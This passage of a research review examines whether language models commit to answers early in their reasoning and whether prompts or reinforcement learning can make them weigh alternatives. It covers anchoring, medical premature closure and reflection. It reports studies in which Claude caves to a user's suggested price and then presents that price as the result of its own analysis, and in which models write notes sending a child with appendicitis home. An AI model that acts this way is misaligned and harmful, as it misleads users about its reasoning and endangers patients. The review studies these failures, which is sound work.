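If that holds up, a model can mention a candidate with almost no effect on its choice, as a doctor can mention a diagnosis only to rule it out. But the experiment was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided beforehand how small a change in final answers would count as no change. The 70% is also unsurprising, because activations from just before a name have to contain the information the model needs to write that name.

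### Answers that form during the reasoning

Models don't always have an answer at the start. *The Last Word Often Wins* tested this on 200 school maths problems with two small, non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 models. The researcher stopped each model after every step of its working and asked it for the answer.

| Steps completed | 3B model: correct | 7B model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
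| One | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 14% | 8% |
| Three | 27% | 14% |
| Four | 24% | 16% |
| All | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the 3B model could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and the 7B model only 4.1%. Both models worked out most of their correct answers as they wrote.

However, the test counts only correct answers. If a model had settled on a wrong total at the start and kept it, the test would have recorded no early answer, though this case would matter most in medicine. The rate is also weak evidence about current frontier models, which can do far longer calculations without writing anything down.

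In *Why2Speak*, the decision to speak or stay silent also seems to form late, since the probe beat the text-only classifier only at the end of the reasoning. This advantage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model states its decision immediately afterwards and the probe may be detecting the next word. The lack of an advantage earlier in the reasoning is more informative, although this result comes from only 196 cases.

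Tests of the model's behaviour suggest that the reasoning had some influence before the probe could detect a decision. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway and asked for a decision, 28% of decisions changed, compared with 40% when they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. The first half of the reasoning had therefore already moved some decisions towards the final one. It may have contained reasons that the model had not yet combined into a decision, or the probe may have missed a decision that was there.

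An answer that forms late can still become firm well before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* studied responses in which reasoning had made a difference, excluding questions the model could answer correctly at once. Confidence usually rose in one jump. In GPT-OSS 20B, the sentence with the largest effect typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. Depending on the test, the jump came on average 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B, but only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. The models often then rechecked their work, with little effect on the answer.

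The researchers also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% for changes before the jump and 72% for changes after it.

The model may only appear to grow more resistant because the researchers left its earlier working intact when they altered the later text. It therefore still had good grounds for its answer, and a random error in a recheck is little reason to abandon a sound derivation. Still, a model could settle on an answer too soon partway through its reasoning, where a probe applied at the start would miss it.

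### What steering adds

Steering experiments are the best evidence against the claim that early probes only pick up features of the question. Pushing the model's activations along a probe's direction reversed many tool-call decisions, while pushing them along an unrelated direction reversed none. If the probe's direction were just a by-product of the question's features, pushing along it should have had no special effect, so the model uses something closely related to what the probe detects.

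Steering could change how a model understands a request, and the model might then reason its way to a different action, even if it had not yet made a decision when it was steered. Similarly, altering the facts on a charge sheet might change a judge's verdict, even though the judge had not decided anything when the sheet arrived.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* responds to this explanation with cases in which a steered model stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them. The written reasoning can't have produced those answers, but steering that lasted until the final word could have. When a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi played basketball, steering may have changed how it interpreted the question, and the model may then have drawn the natural conclusion.

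The researchers conclude only that the direction is available before the reasoning, has a meaning relevant to the answer and influences it. A probe alone could establish much less. GPT-OSS 20B may be an exception.

Steering also can't show whether a model would change its decision when given reasons, because it changes numbers inside the model without offering any argument. A model might still make a tool call under the strongest steering but skip it if the user added "don't look anything up". It might also make a tool call despite any argument in words, even though steering easily reverses that decision.

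### Persuasion and copying

To test resistance, researchers have to give a model contrary reasons, and *The Last Word Often Wins* shows how easily such a test can mislead. Many studies insert errors into different parts of a chain of thought to find which parts the model relies on. In this paper, the working for school maths problems ended with a sentence that stated the answer. When the researcher corrupted the last third of the working, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. With the answer sentence removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the first result doesn't show that the last reasoning steps matter most.

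The smaller models mostly copied the stated answer. When given correct working that ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the wrong answer every time. The related 32B model did so in 1% of cases, so this problem may not apply to larger models. But when a small model changes its answer, an argument may not be the reason.

The misleading reasoning in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* avoids this problem because it never stated the opposite answer. But the models' first answers were correct, so all of the misleading reasoning was faulty, and a model was right to keep its answer.

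### Three criteria for a commitment

Each part of the definition of an early commitment gives a criterion that researchers can test:

- It is readable early. A probe can predict it before the reasoning, and does so better than the words of the question would allow.
- It influences the outcome. Changing it alters the final answer more often than an equally large, unrelated change does.
- It resists contrary reasons. The model keeps it despite reasons that would have persuaded the same model if it had started with no preference.

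The last criterion needs the comparison because a model that keeps its answer when given a weak argument may just be evaluating the argument correctly. Most of the kidney specialists' wrong first diagnoses would not meet that criterion.

The tasks studied so far meet the criteria to different degrees:

| Task | Readable early? | Influences the outcome? | Resists contrary reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
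| Deciding whether to call a tool | Yes, but with no text-only comparison | Yes, in many cases | Not tested |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | Yes, but with no text-only comparison | Yes, in small models | 82% of answers survived faulty reasoning |
| Spotting an anachronism | Yes, but with no text-only comparison | Yes in small models, little sign in GPT-OSS 20B | 32% survived faulty reasoning |
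| Working out the order of three objects | Partly | Yes, in small models | 68% survived faulty reasoning |
| Recalling a fact for a multiple-choice test | Yes, in several larger models | Not tested by steering | At least one clear reversal |
| Solving school maths problems | Rarely, for correct answers in small models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deciding whether to join a conversation | Barely better than from the text | Not tested | Not tested |

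Judgements of acceptability come closest to meeting all three. But the models were small, none was a reasoning model, and the answers they stuck to were correct. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that sticking to an answer can be useful, because a model that starts out confident and then makes a mistake in its reasoning may do better to return to its first answer than to accept the conclusion that the mistake leads to.

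The same habit would make a model keep a wrong first answer despite a sound objection. Apart from single examples, such as the Python question on which DeepSeek-R1 abandoned a wrong early preference, these studies didn't test whether reasoning models keep a wrong first answer when the evidence is against it.

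## What happens to a model's answers when it is told to consider alternatives?

When a language model is told to doubt its answer, it readily writes caveats and counter-arguments, but the answer often stays the same or gets no better. Prompts have had larger effects when they named another answer, removed a misleading sentence or allowed the model not to answer. These prompts can improve results a good deal, though perhaps without changing which answer the model favours at the start.

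Nearly all the evidence is behavioural: researchers compare what models write under different prompts. Most of them compare accuracy, which can hide much of what happened. If a prompt produces C corrections and B backfires on N questions, accuracy changes by

(C − B) / N

If a prompt turns 3 wrong answers right and 1 right answer wrong on 100 questions, accuracy rises by two points. It rises by the same amount if the prompt corrects 22 answers and spoils 20. Lambe and colleagues counted both kinds of change for their medical students, but few studies of models do.

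### "Could you be wrong?"

In July 2025, Hills asked ChatGPT-4o this question in three kinds of conversation, each time after it had answered. Hills ran each kind more than ten times with similar results, and three other models behaved comparably.

In one conversation, ChatGPT had to assign each of 14 words to either John or Sara. It gave all seven domestic words, such as "home" and "wedding", to Sara and all seven work words, such as "salary", to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, ChatGPT replied that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list, but did not do so.

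In another conversation, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. It chose option A, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was also available. After the follow-up question, it noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional and listed reasons why A might be wrong. Hills takes this as evidence that the model can evaluate its own response, but doesn't report that the model chose a different option.

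The most useful change came when ChatGPT explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people faced with many options are less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. At first it presented the effect as established. After the question, it mentioned failed replications and publication bias, which matter because a meta-analysis of 50 experiments found an average effect of virtually zero. It softened its conclusion but still called the effect real under certain conditions.

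A model can almost always truthfully answer yes to "Could you be wrong?" Hills would have had to ask the same question after correct, well-supported answers to find out whether the model's doubts track real mistakes. If a model can produce equally persuasive doubts about those answers, its doubts do little to help the user decide which answers to distrust. Hills recommends repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. In a moral dilemma, this eventually brought up the bias that the original researchers had found, a preference for doing nothing, along with many others. A longer list of criticisms is more likely to include the right one, as was true of the medical students' lists of diagnoses, but someone still has to recognise it.

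A model can easily change its answer when a follow-up question suggests a different one. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models acted as pricing strategists and read a description of a product that cost $12 to make. In some conversations, after the model recommended a price, the user asked "Are you sure?" and mentioned a price that an intern, a manager or a consulting firm had supposedly suggested.

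Claude often switched to almost exactly the suggested price. It also rewrote its justification to present the new price as the result of its own analysis. When the suggestion was far from Claude's original figure but still plausible, its answers after repeated challenges were mostly either at the suggested price or near the original, with very few in between. Claude would presumably have compromised more often if it had weighed both figures, so it seems to have either given in or held firm.

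Under repeated pressure, Claude kept rejecting a price of $10, which was below the cost of production, in 87% of the conversations that were still unresolved. It kept rejecting $160, which the researchers considered equally indefensible, in only 19%. GPT-5.4 Mini revised its prices more cautiously and continued to reject most suggestions that made no economic sense.

These reversals are poor evidence that doubt improves judgement. The user offered no new facts about the product, only a number and some pressure. The car experts who valued the old Opel also moved their estimates in the direction the questioner indicated, but they had to think of arguments against the price. Cohen and Hage-Youssef note that some earlier studies found models overconfident in their first answers, while others found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers. A model can evidently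 abandon an answer too easily when a user objects and still fail to question it unprompted.

### Prompts against anchoring

An anchor is supposed to have little bearing on the right answer, so researchers can measure its pull directly. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 questions for this purpose, a set they call SynAnchors. Sixty of them work in two steps. The model first says whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

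A = |median_high − median_low| / |anchor_high − anchor_low|

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Applying the same calculation to the average prices in the Opel experiment gives 0.47 without the request for counter-arguments and 0.16 with it. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. The other 40 questions followed an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine stopped on. These counted as anchored if the number changed the model's estimates significantly and by more than 20% on average.

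Across 11 models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61%. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had 27%, so the reasoning models' advantage may be due as much to size and general ability as to reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then tried several remedies on two small models. The share of anchored questions changed as follows:

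| Addition to the conversation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| An instruction to think cautiously | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| A relevant background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A request to rethink the answer and improve it | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| A request to set independent criteria, then reason | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Asking the models to rethink left slightly more questions anchored. The first answer may have acted as a second anchor, since the new prompt displayed it again. But with only 100 questions, a change of three or four points is just three or four questions.

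The request for independent criteria comes closest to a consider-the-alternative prompt. It told the model to ask how it would assess the question without a reference value. On the two-step questions, it reduced the share of anchored answers from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. On questions with an irrelevant number, it raised the share in both models, from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Dwelling on a number the model would otherwise have ignored may give that number more influence.

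This prompt also gave the models up to 128 tokens to reason. The standard instructions told them to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so a model told to "think cautiously" had almost no room to do so. Llama's improvement could therefore have come from the independent criteria or from the extra room to reason. A prompt that allowed 128 tokens of ordinary reasoning would have helped to separate these explanations.

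Unusually for this literature, Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same conversation in Llama. One run is normal, and in another the researchers add noise to selected words so that the model's answer changes. In the last, they keep the noise but restore a single activation to its normal value. The importance of that activation is

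ΔD = D(P_normal ‖ P_noisy) − D(P_normal ‖ P_restored)

where each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token and D measures how far one set is from another. A large value means that restoring this activation brought the model most of the way back to its normal answer. On the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the earlier of the model's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that reasoning can dilute it.

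However, they traced only ten questions and didn't repeat the tracing with their remedies, so the analysis shows where the anchor entered the computation but not whether any prompt changed what happened there. An instruction placed after the anchor could change only how strongly later tokens draw on it.

Reminders had also failed on older and larger models. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 12 forecasting questions, such as the temperature at a beer festival, each with a high or a low prediction from a supposed expert. On one question, the two predictions were 16 units apart, and GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions were 15.3 apart. The gap between answers was 15.9 with step-by-step reasoning, 15.6 with an instruction to ignore the prediction, and 14.9 with an instruction to reflect. The other questions showed no consistent improvement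 either.

Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, its answer without a prediction lay between its answers with the high and low predictions, and seeing both brought it back almost exactly to that original answer. On the other four, it did not return to its original answer. On one of these, it answered 6 without a prediction, 9 or about 12 with one, and 10 with both. The model seems to have chosen a value between the experts' predictions rather than resisted them. That helps when the alternatives are wrong in opposite directions, as they happened to be in most of these questions.

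Moving towards an expert's prediction may also be sensible. Lou measured how far the predictions moved the answers, not whether the answers became less accurate, so the experiment can't distinguish bias from reasonable use of evidence.

### Making a case for every option

A model can list alternatives without seriously considering any of them. *More Bias, Less Bias* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiasPrompting, a method for multiple-choice questions that makes this harder. The model first writes a short argument for each option as though it were correct. It then receives the question again with all the arguments and chooses an answer. Because it hasn't stated an answer before this point, it has no earlier choice to defend.

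Vu and colleagues compared BiasPrompting with answering directly and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They used five tests, mostly of common sense, and three models with 7 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model. BiasPrompting beat direct answers in 12 of the 15 combinations of test and model and tied in one. It also beat step-by-step reasoning in 12.

| Test | Mistral: direct | Mistral: BiasPrompting | Gemma: direct | Gemma: BiasPrompting |
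|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge, 5 options | 65.1% | 66.0% | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Multi-step facts, 2 options | 63.8% | 67.7% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Physical common sense, 2 options | 75.1% | 74.2% | 48.9% | 54.2% |
| Dates, 6 options | 35.6% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Causes, 2 options | 53.5% | 62.6% | 51.9% | 51.9% |

The third model, DeepSeek-7B, changed by −1.6 to +2.4 points. Vu and colleagues state that all the improvements were statistically significant, but that can't be right, because one of DeepSeek's was 0.1 points on 1,838 questions, or about two questions. Even Mistral's nine-point gain on causes was measured on only 187 questions and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold under the test they used. Only three of the 12 gains clearly pass it: Mistral's on multi-step facts, and Gemma's on everyday knowledge and physical common sense.

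Gemma's gains are real but are probably weak evidence about commitment. Its direct answers on physical common sense were no better than guesses, so it may have had no commitment for the arguments to change. A model like that could benefit from almost any prompt that made it retrieve relevant facts.

The arguments could also be weak. When asked where a revolving door serves as a security measure, the model argued for the bank by writing that revolving doors control the flow of people, and it wrote nearly the same thing for the library, the department store and the mall. These arguments give no reason to prefer one building to another. In structured reflection, doctors list the findings that count against each diagnosis as well as those that support it. BiasPrompting leaves out the step of listing evidence against each answer.

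With Gemma, BiasPrompting usually scored higher than step-by-step reasoning while using fewer tokens in total, so extra text alone doesn't explain that advantage. This is better evidence about the effect of length than most such methods have, but the comparison with direct answers doesn't control for length. When Vu and colleagues let the models reason step by step before the final choice, accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell, in one case from 57.5% to 46.1%.

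### Taking out the misleading sentence

A program can edit a bias out of a question instead of warning the model about it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, using a method based partly on Croskerry's account of how doctors can correct their own biases. A language model splits the prompt into sentences and checks each one for bias. If it finds any, it identifies the type and rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds no more bias, and only then answers the question.

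To test this, Lyu and colleagues added misleading sentences to two-option questions about central-bank statements, biomedical research and law. One sentence stated that most people choose option B, another that B is right 70% of the time, and another that wrongly choosing A will bring severe punishment. The right answer was always A. With all three kinds of sentence present, GPT-4o achieved the following accuracy on 100 questions in each field:

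| Method | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19% | 0% | 9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Warning about bias | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Feedback on its own answer | 49% | 1% | 42% |
| One rewrite of the prompt | 88% | 77% | 85% |
| Repeated search and rewriting | 96% | 88% | 94% |

These are by far the largest improvements from any prompt in this literature, but they come from removing the misleading sentences from the question. A hospital would get a similar result by removing a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter before the doctor reads it. That may be excellent practice, but it doesn't show that a doctor who had read the letter could have overcome its influence. The warning and the feedback are fairer tests of that because they left the misleading sentences in place, and neither helped on the medical questions.

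This design could also hardly have revealed a backfire. Every added sentence pointed to the wrong one of two answers, so a model that automatically rejected whatever the prompt favoured would have scored 100%. The trial in which residents received referral diagnoses was a stricter test because some of those diagnoses were correct, and reflection still raised accuracy on them. It is also not clear that GPT-4o was being irrational, because a model unsure of the answer would have good reason to choose B if B really were right 70% of the time and mistakes about A really were punished.

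Some attempts at debiasing made answers less accurate. When Lyu and colleagues showed GPT-4o contrasting examples of biased and unbiased decisions, its average accuracy in finance fell from 61.5% to 24.5%. They suggest that such examples add so much material that they drastically change the prompt.

### Permission not to answer

Medical researchers Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured premature closure by giving models questions they shouldn't answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions, so any option a model chose on those was wrong.

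The ordinary prompt already allowed the models to abstain. The safety prompt added that they must abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgement was always safer than guessing. In both sets, the models answered on average about 70% of the unanswerable questions with the ordinary prompt and 48% with the safety prompt.

Handler and colleagues also used 861 health conversations from the HealthBench test and 191 requests that doctors designed to provoke unsafe answers. They used a milder safety prompt here, telling models to recommend immediate care if a situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. The table shows how often each model committed itself when it should have held back, first under the ordinary prompt and then under the safety prompt.

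| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench | Provocative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

All the changes are in the right direction, but they needn't mean that any model reconsidered its diagnosis. Suppose that a model answers only if

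p₁ > t

where p₁ is the probability it gives to its favourite option and t is a threshold. It favours pneumonia with a probability of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5 it answers "pneumonia", and with a threshold of 0.8 it abstains. The safety prompt could raise t in this way and leave the favourite, and its probability, exactly as they were.

The results on answerable questions, those that still had a right option, fit this explanation. In four of the five models, accuracy on these questions fell by only 1.0 percentage point on average. A higher threshold would have this effect if models were usually more confident when the right option was present. Grok 3 improved the most on unanswerable questions but also lost more accuracy on answerable ones, as expected if its threshold had risen too far.

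The models may instead have examined the options more carefully and noticed that none was right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which option a model favoured when it abstained. Handler and colleagues had abstaining models leave the choice blank, so their results can't show this.

For a patient, a higher threshold for settling on a diagnosis may be enough. An answer that still ranks pneumonia first, but leaves the diagnosis open and includes a question about what else the patient has taken, avoids the worst consequence of the mistake. Similarly, some doctors who used the SLOW checklist kept a wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan.

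The HealthBench results suggest that models respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. When a conversation lacked necessary details but contained no obvious danger, models answered without asking for more in 73% to 96% of cases under the ordinary prompt. When the situation was potentially urgent, they failed to respond with appropriate caution in only 5% to 36%. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause, Grok 3 first gave a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice. Under the safety prompt, it gave a safer reply that discussed alternative diagnoses only briefly and concentrated on getting the patient examined.

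A model can also reach the right diagnosis and still act wrongly. One provocative request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 supported the plan under both prompts, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same notes. Listing more alternatives would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already named the right diagnosis.

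GPT-5.4 scored these conversations, though it was also one of the models tested and had the lowest rate on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7, as a second judge, agreed fairly well with its scores. Handler and colleagues finished their tests in April 2026, and developers have since released stronger models that may abstain more readily.

### Facts the model never asks for

Doctors have to ask for the facts that an exam question supplies. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for them too. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, from the first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a plan.

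Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results that often determine treatment. Several requested just one or two items before answering. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. Better models may both ask more questions and interpret the answers better, so the correlation doesn't prove that asking more would have fixed the models' mistakes.

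Braitsch and colleagues also followed each diagnosis from the first round to the last. Of the 323 that began wrong or only partly right, 111 (34%) ended fully right, while 156 (51%) of the 307 that began right were no longer fully right at the end. These figures overstate the harm done by the new facts, because the standard rose between rounds. Most of the diagnoses that got worse still named the right disease and only lacked the genetic subtype or risk class that the last round required. For the same reason, many of the diagnoses that failed to improve may have been incomplete, not cases where the model stuck to a wrong answer.

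Among the best models, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Some language models can therefore recover from an imperfect early diagnosis, at least when they receive new facts.

The failures were hard to see in the models' written reasoning. An AI evaluator scored the reasoning of 17 models on a scale that included how well they considered competing diagnoses, and 91% of the texts met the threshold for high quality. The evaluator found a reasoning error such as premature closure in only 9% of them. Yet across all 32 models, the average accuracy score was 56%. A model can reason well about the information it has but never request the test that would have changed its diagnosis.

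*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) compared models' diagnoses when they had to gather the facts themselves with their diagnoses when they received all the facts at once. In the first condition, six models interviewed and examined simulated patients, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leading diagnosis was right 17% of the time at the provisional stage and 35% at the end, compared with 69% when it received all the facts at once. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 12%, 23% and 61%. Chiu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy when models gathered the facts themselves partly to fixation on first hypotheses and to stopping too soon.

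Neither of these studies compared prompts, so they don't show whether an instruction to consider alternatives would have helped. It might help if considering another diagnosis led the model to ask for the fact that would settle the diagnosis. For the man with a fever and wide pupils, a researcher should therefore record whether the model asks about drug use, because listing "cocaine" as an alternative doesn't help him by itself.

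Braitsch and colleagues cite an experiment in which several AI agents discussed difficult cases, with one acting as devil's advocate, and accuracy rose from 0% to 76%. This is less impressive than it sounds because the agents had no correct answers to lose. Researchers would also need to test a devil's advocate on cases that the agents had initially diagnosed correctly.

### What the tests could detect

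To show that a prompt improves decisions by changing an early commitment, a study would have to count the wrong answers the prompt corrects and the right answers it spoils, rule out the effect of extra text, and look at the model's internal activity. None of these studies did all three.

| Study | Corrections and backfires | Length control | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | Not counted | None | Not examined |
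| Cohen and Hage-Youssef | Not counted; no single price was correct | None | Not examined |
| Huang and colleagues | Not counted | None | Traced, but not under the remedies |
| Lou | Not counted | None | Not examined |
| Vu and colleagues | Accuracy only, plus questions that one method alone solved | Partial: fewer tokens than step-by-step reasoning | Not examined |
| Lyu and colleagues | Accuracy only | None | Not examined |
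| Handler and colleagues | Partial: separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions | None | Not examined |
| Braitsch and colleagues | Counted between rounds, with no comparison of prompts | None | Not examined |
| Chiu and colleagues | Accuracy at each stage, with no comparison of prompts | None | Not examined |

The lack of length controls matters most where the prompt gave a non-reasoning model its only chance to reason before answering, as in Llama's improvement on the anchoring questions. A reasoning model already writes at length before it answers, so a few hundred extra tokens may help it less, and improvements in small non-reasoning models may not carry over to it at all.

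Outsiders can't probe most of the models that Handler and colleagues tested, but they can probe DeepSeek-R1, as Boppana and colleagues did. Using a similar probe with and without the safety prompt could show whether the model still favoured the same wrong option when it abstained.

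## Can training make a model keep alternatives open?

Training can make a model list more possible answers, ignore a misleading hint, or reach its answer later in its reasoning. No work so far directly shows that training makes a reasoning model more likely to abandon a wrong early decision when later evidence contradicts it.

Developers could have three aims. They could train for better first answers, so that a model identifies cocaine as soon as it reads about the man with a fever and wide pupils. They could train for revision, so that a model that starts with pneumonia drops it when it reads about the pupils. Or they could train for later commitment, so that the model doesn't strongly favour any diagnosis until it has weighed the findings. The Brazilian residents who studied what distinguishes similar diseases probably improved mostly in their first answers, and a model can improve in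 the same way without becoming more open to alternatives.

### What a reward for the right answer teaches

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program gives each response a reward (1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one), and training makes the better responses more likely. In the common version that Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build on in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, response i receives an "advantage" of

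A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r_i is its reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. If a response finds the right answer and then rechecks it four times, training reinforces the rechecks as much as the step that found the answer, even if no recheck could have changed anything.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often such reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion weights. Another language model marked each candidate answer in the responses, and they counted the text between consecutive candidates as reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The models generated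 between 17% and 48% of their tokens after the first candidate, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B finished with an average accuracy of 84.7%. If reflection accounted for 1.4 to 3.5 points of that, it corrected between about a twelfth and a fifth of the wrong first answers, after subtracting the right answers it made wrong. This model also generated about 10,000 tokens on average before its first candidate answer, so that answer wasn't a decision encoded early.

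To see what models learn from reflection, Kang and colleagues trained two non-reasoning models on worked solutions that they had cut off after the first, second, and up to the sixth candidate answer. Each set contained the same number of tokens. Training on six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about four points. They also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the improvement came from first answers:

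| Training | Gain from first answers | Gain from later reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with six candidates instead of one | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B model | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B model | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

The solutions in the first row mostly repeated the right answer, so they gave the models few corrections to imitate. Kang and colleagues therefore took about 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions that contained a real correction. When no solution contained one, Llama-3.1-8B changed a wrong candidate answer to a right one 5.0% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.1% of the time. When every solution contained one, the rates were 5.3% and 3.6%. Imitating examples of people or models correcting themselves is apparently not enough to teach a model when to change its answer.

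A reward on the final answer can sometimes improve revision, however. Suppose that a is the share of first answers that are right, ρ the chance that reflection repairs a wrong one, and δ the chance that it spoils a right one. Final accuracy is then

a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + a(1 − ρ − δ)

*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about videos, points out that this reward values a right first answer at only 1 − ρ − δ. If reflection rarely changes anything, that value is close to 1 and almost all the training pressure is on first answers. If ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the value is 0.4. In the video experiments, reinforcement learning changed the net effect of reflection from harmful to helpful but did not improve first answers, the reverse of what Kang and colleagues found. The video models may have had more to gain from improving reflection because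 it was initially harming their answers.

Rewarding improvement instead of final accuracy would create a worse incentive, because a model would get more reward for making a mistake and correcting it than for being right throughout. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) avoids this problem. It first trains a model on good critiques of its own work, then rewards reflection that contributes to a correct solution. But its definition of effective reflection includes confirming reasoning that was already correct, so a model could get some of this reward without ever changing an answer.

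### Rewarding answers that arrive late

Gai and colleagues tried to train later commitment directly. They cut each response at six evenly spaced points, from before the first word to the end, and made the model answer ten times at each. With c₁ to c₆ for the shares of those answers that were correct, they calculated

P = η(0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

and subtracted P from the advantage of every token in the response. The constant η sets the strength. A response in which the share of right answers climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a P of −0.7η, which amounts to a bonus. One that starts right and ends wrong incurs a penalty.

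The gains were large on hard puzzles in Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 936 from 467, 55 and 524. A model with 3 billion weights solved 19.1% of these puzzles after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.1% with the new term. Some of this gain came from partial credit for wrong responses that had been on the right track, but applying the term only to correct responses still added 24 points. The gain on easy puzzles was about two points, and three models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points on science questions. On a 30-problem maths competition, where the model had 64 attempts at each problem, the reported gain of 6.6 points amounts to two more problems solved.

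It is less clear that the models committed later. The formula penalises early correctness rather than early commitment. A model that starts and ends with the same diagnosis has a P of zero, whether that diagnosis is pneumonia or cocaine. Moving from pneumonia to cocaine earns the full bonus, so the method rewards the kind of revision that would help the patient. But it can hardly act on the decision made before the reasoning. At the first cut the model has written nothing, so c₁ is the same for every response to a question, apart from sampling noise, and can't favour one response over another. Training therefore selects among ways of reasoning, and any change in the early decision would be a side effect. Gai and colleagues used no probe that could have detected such a change.

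During ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown, some of their models stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When the researchers told one of these models, "Please verbalize your thinking process," it wrote out reasoning again but solved only 59% of 100 puzzles, compared with 98% for a model that had kept reasoning throughout training. Its reasoning contained 169 flaws, compared with two in the other model's. The prompt may not have lowered accuracy, since these were two different models, but it evidently got the model to write out its reasoning without restoring its skill at solving the puzzles.

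### Many paths from one starting point

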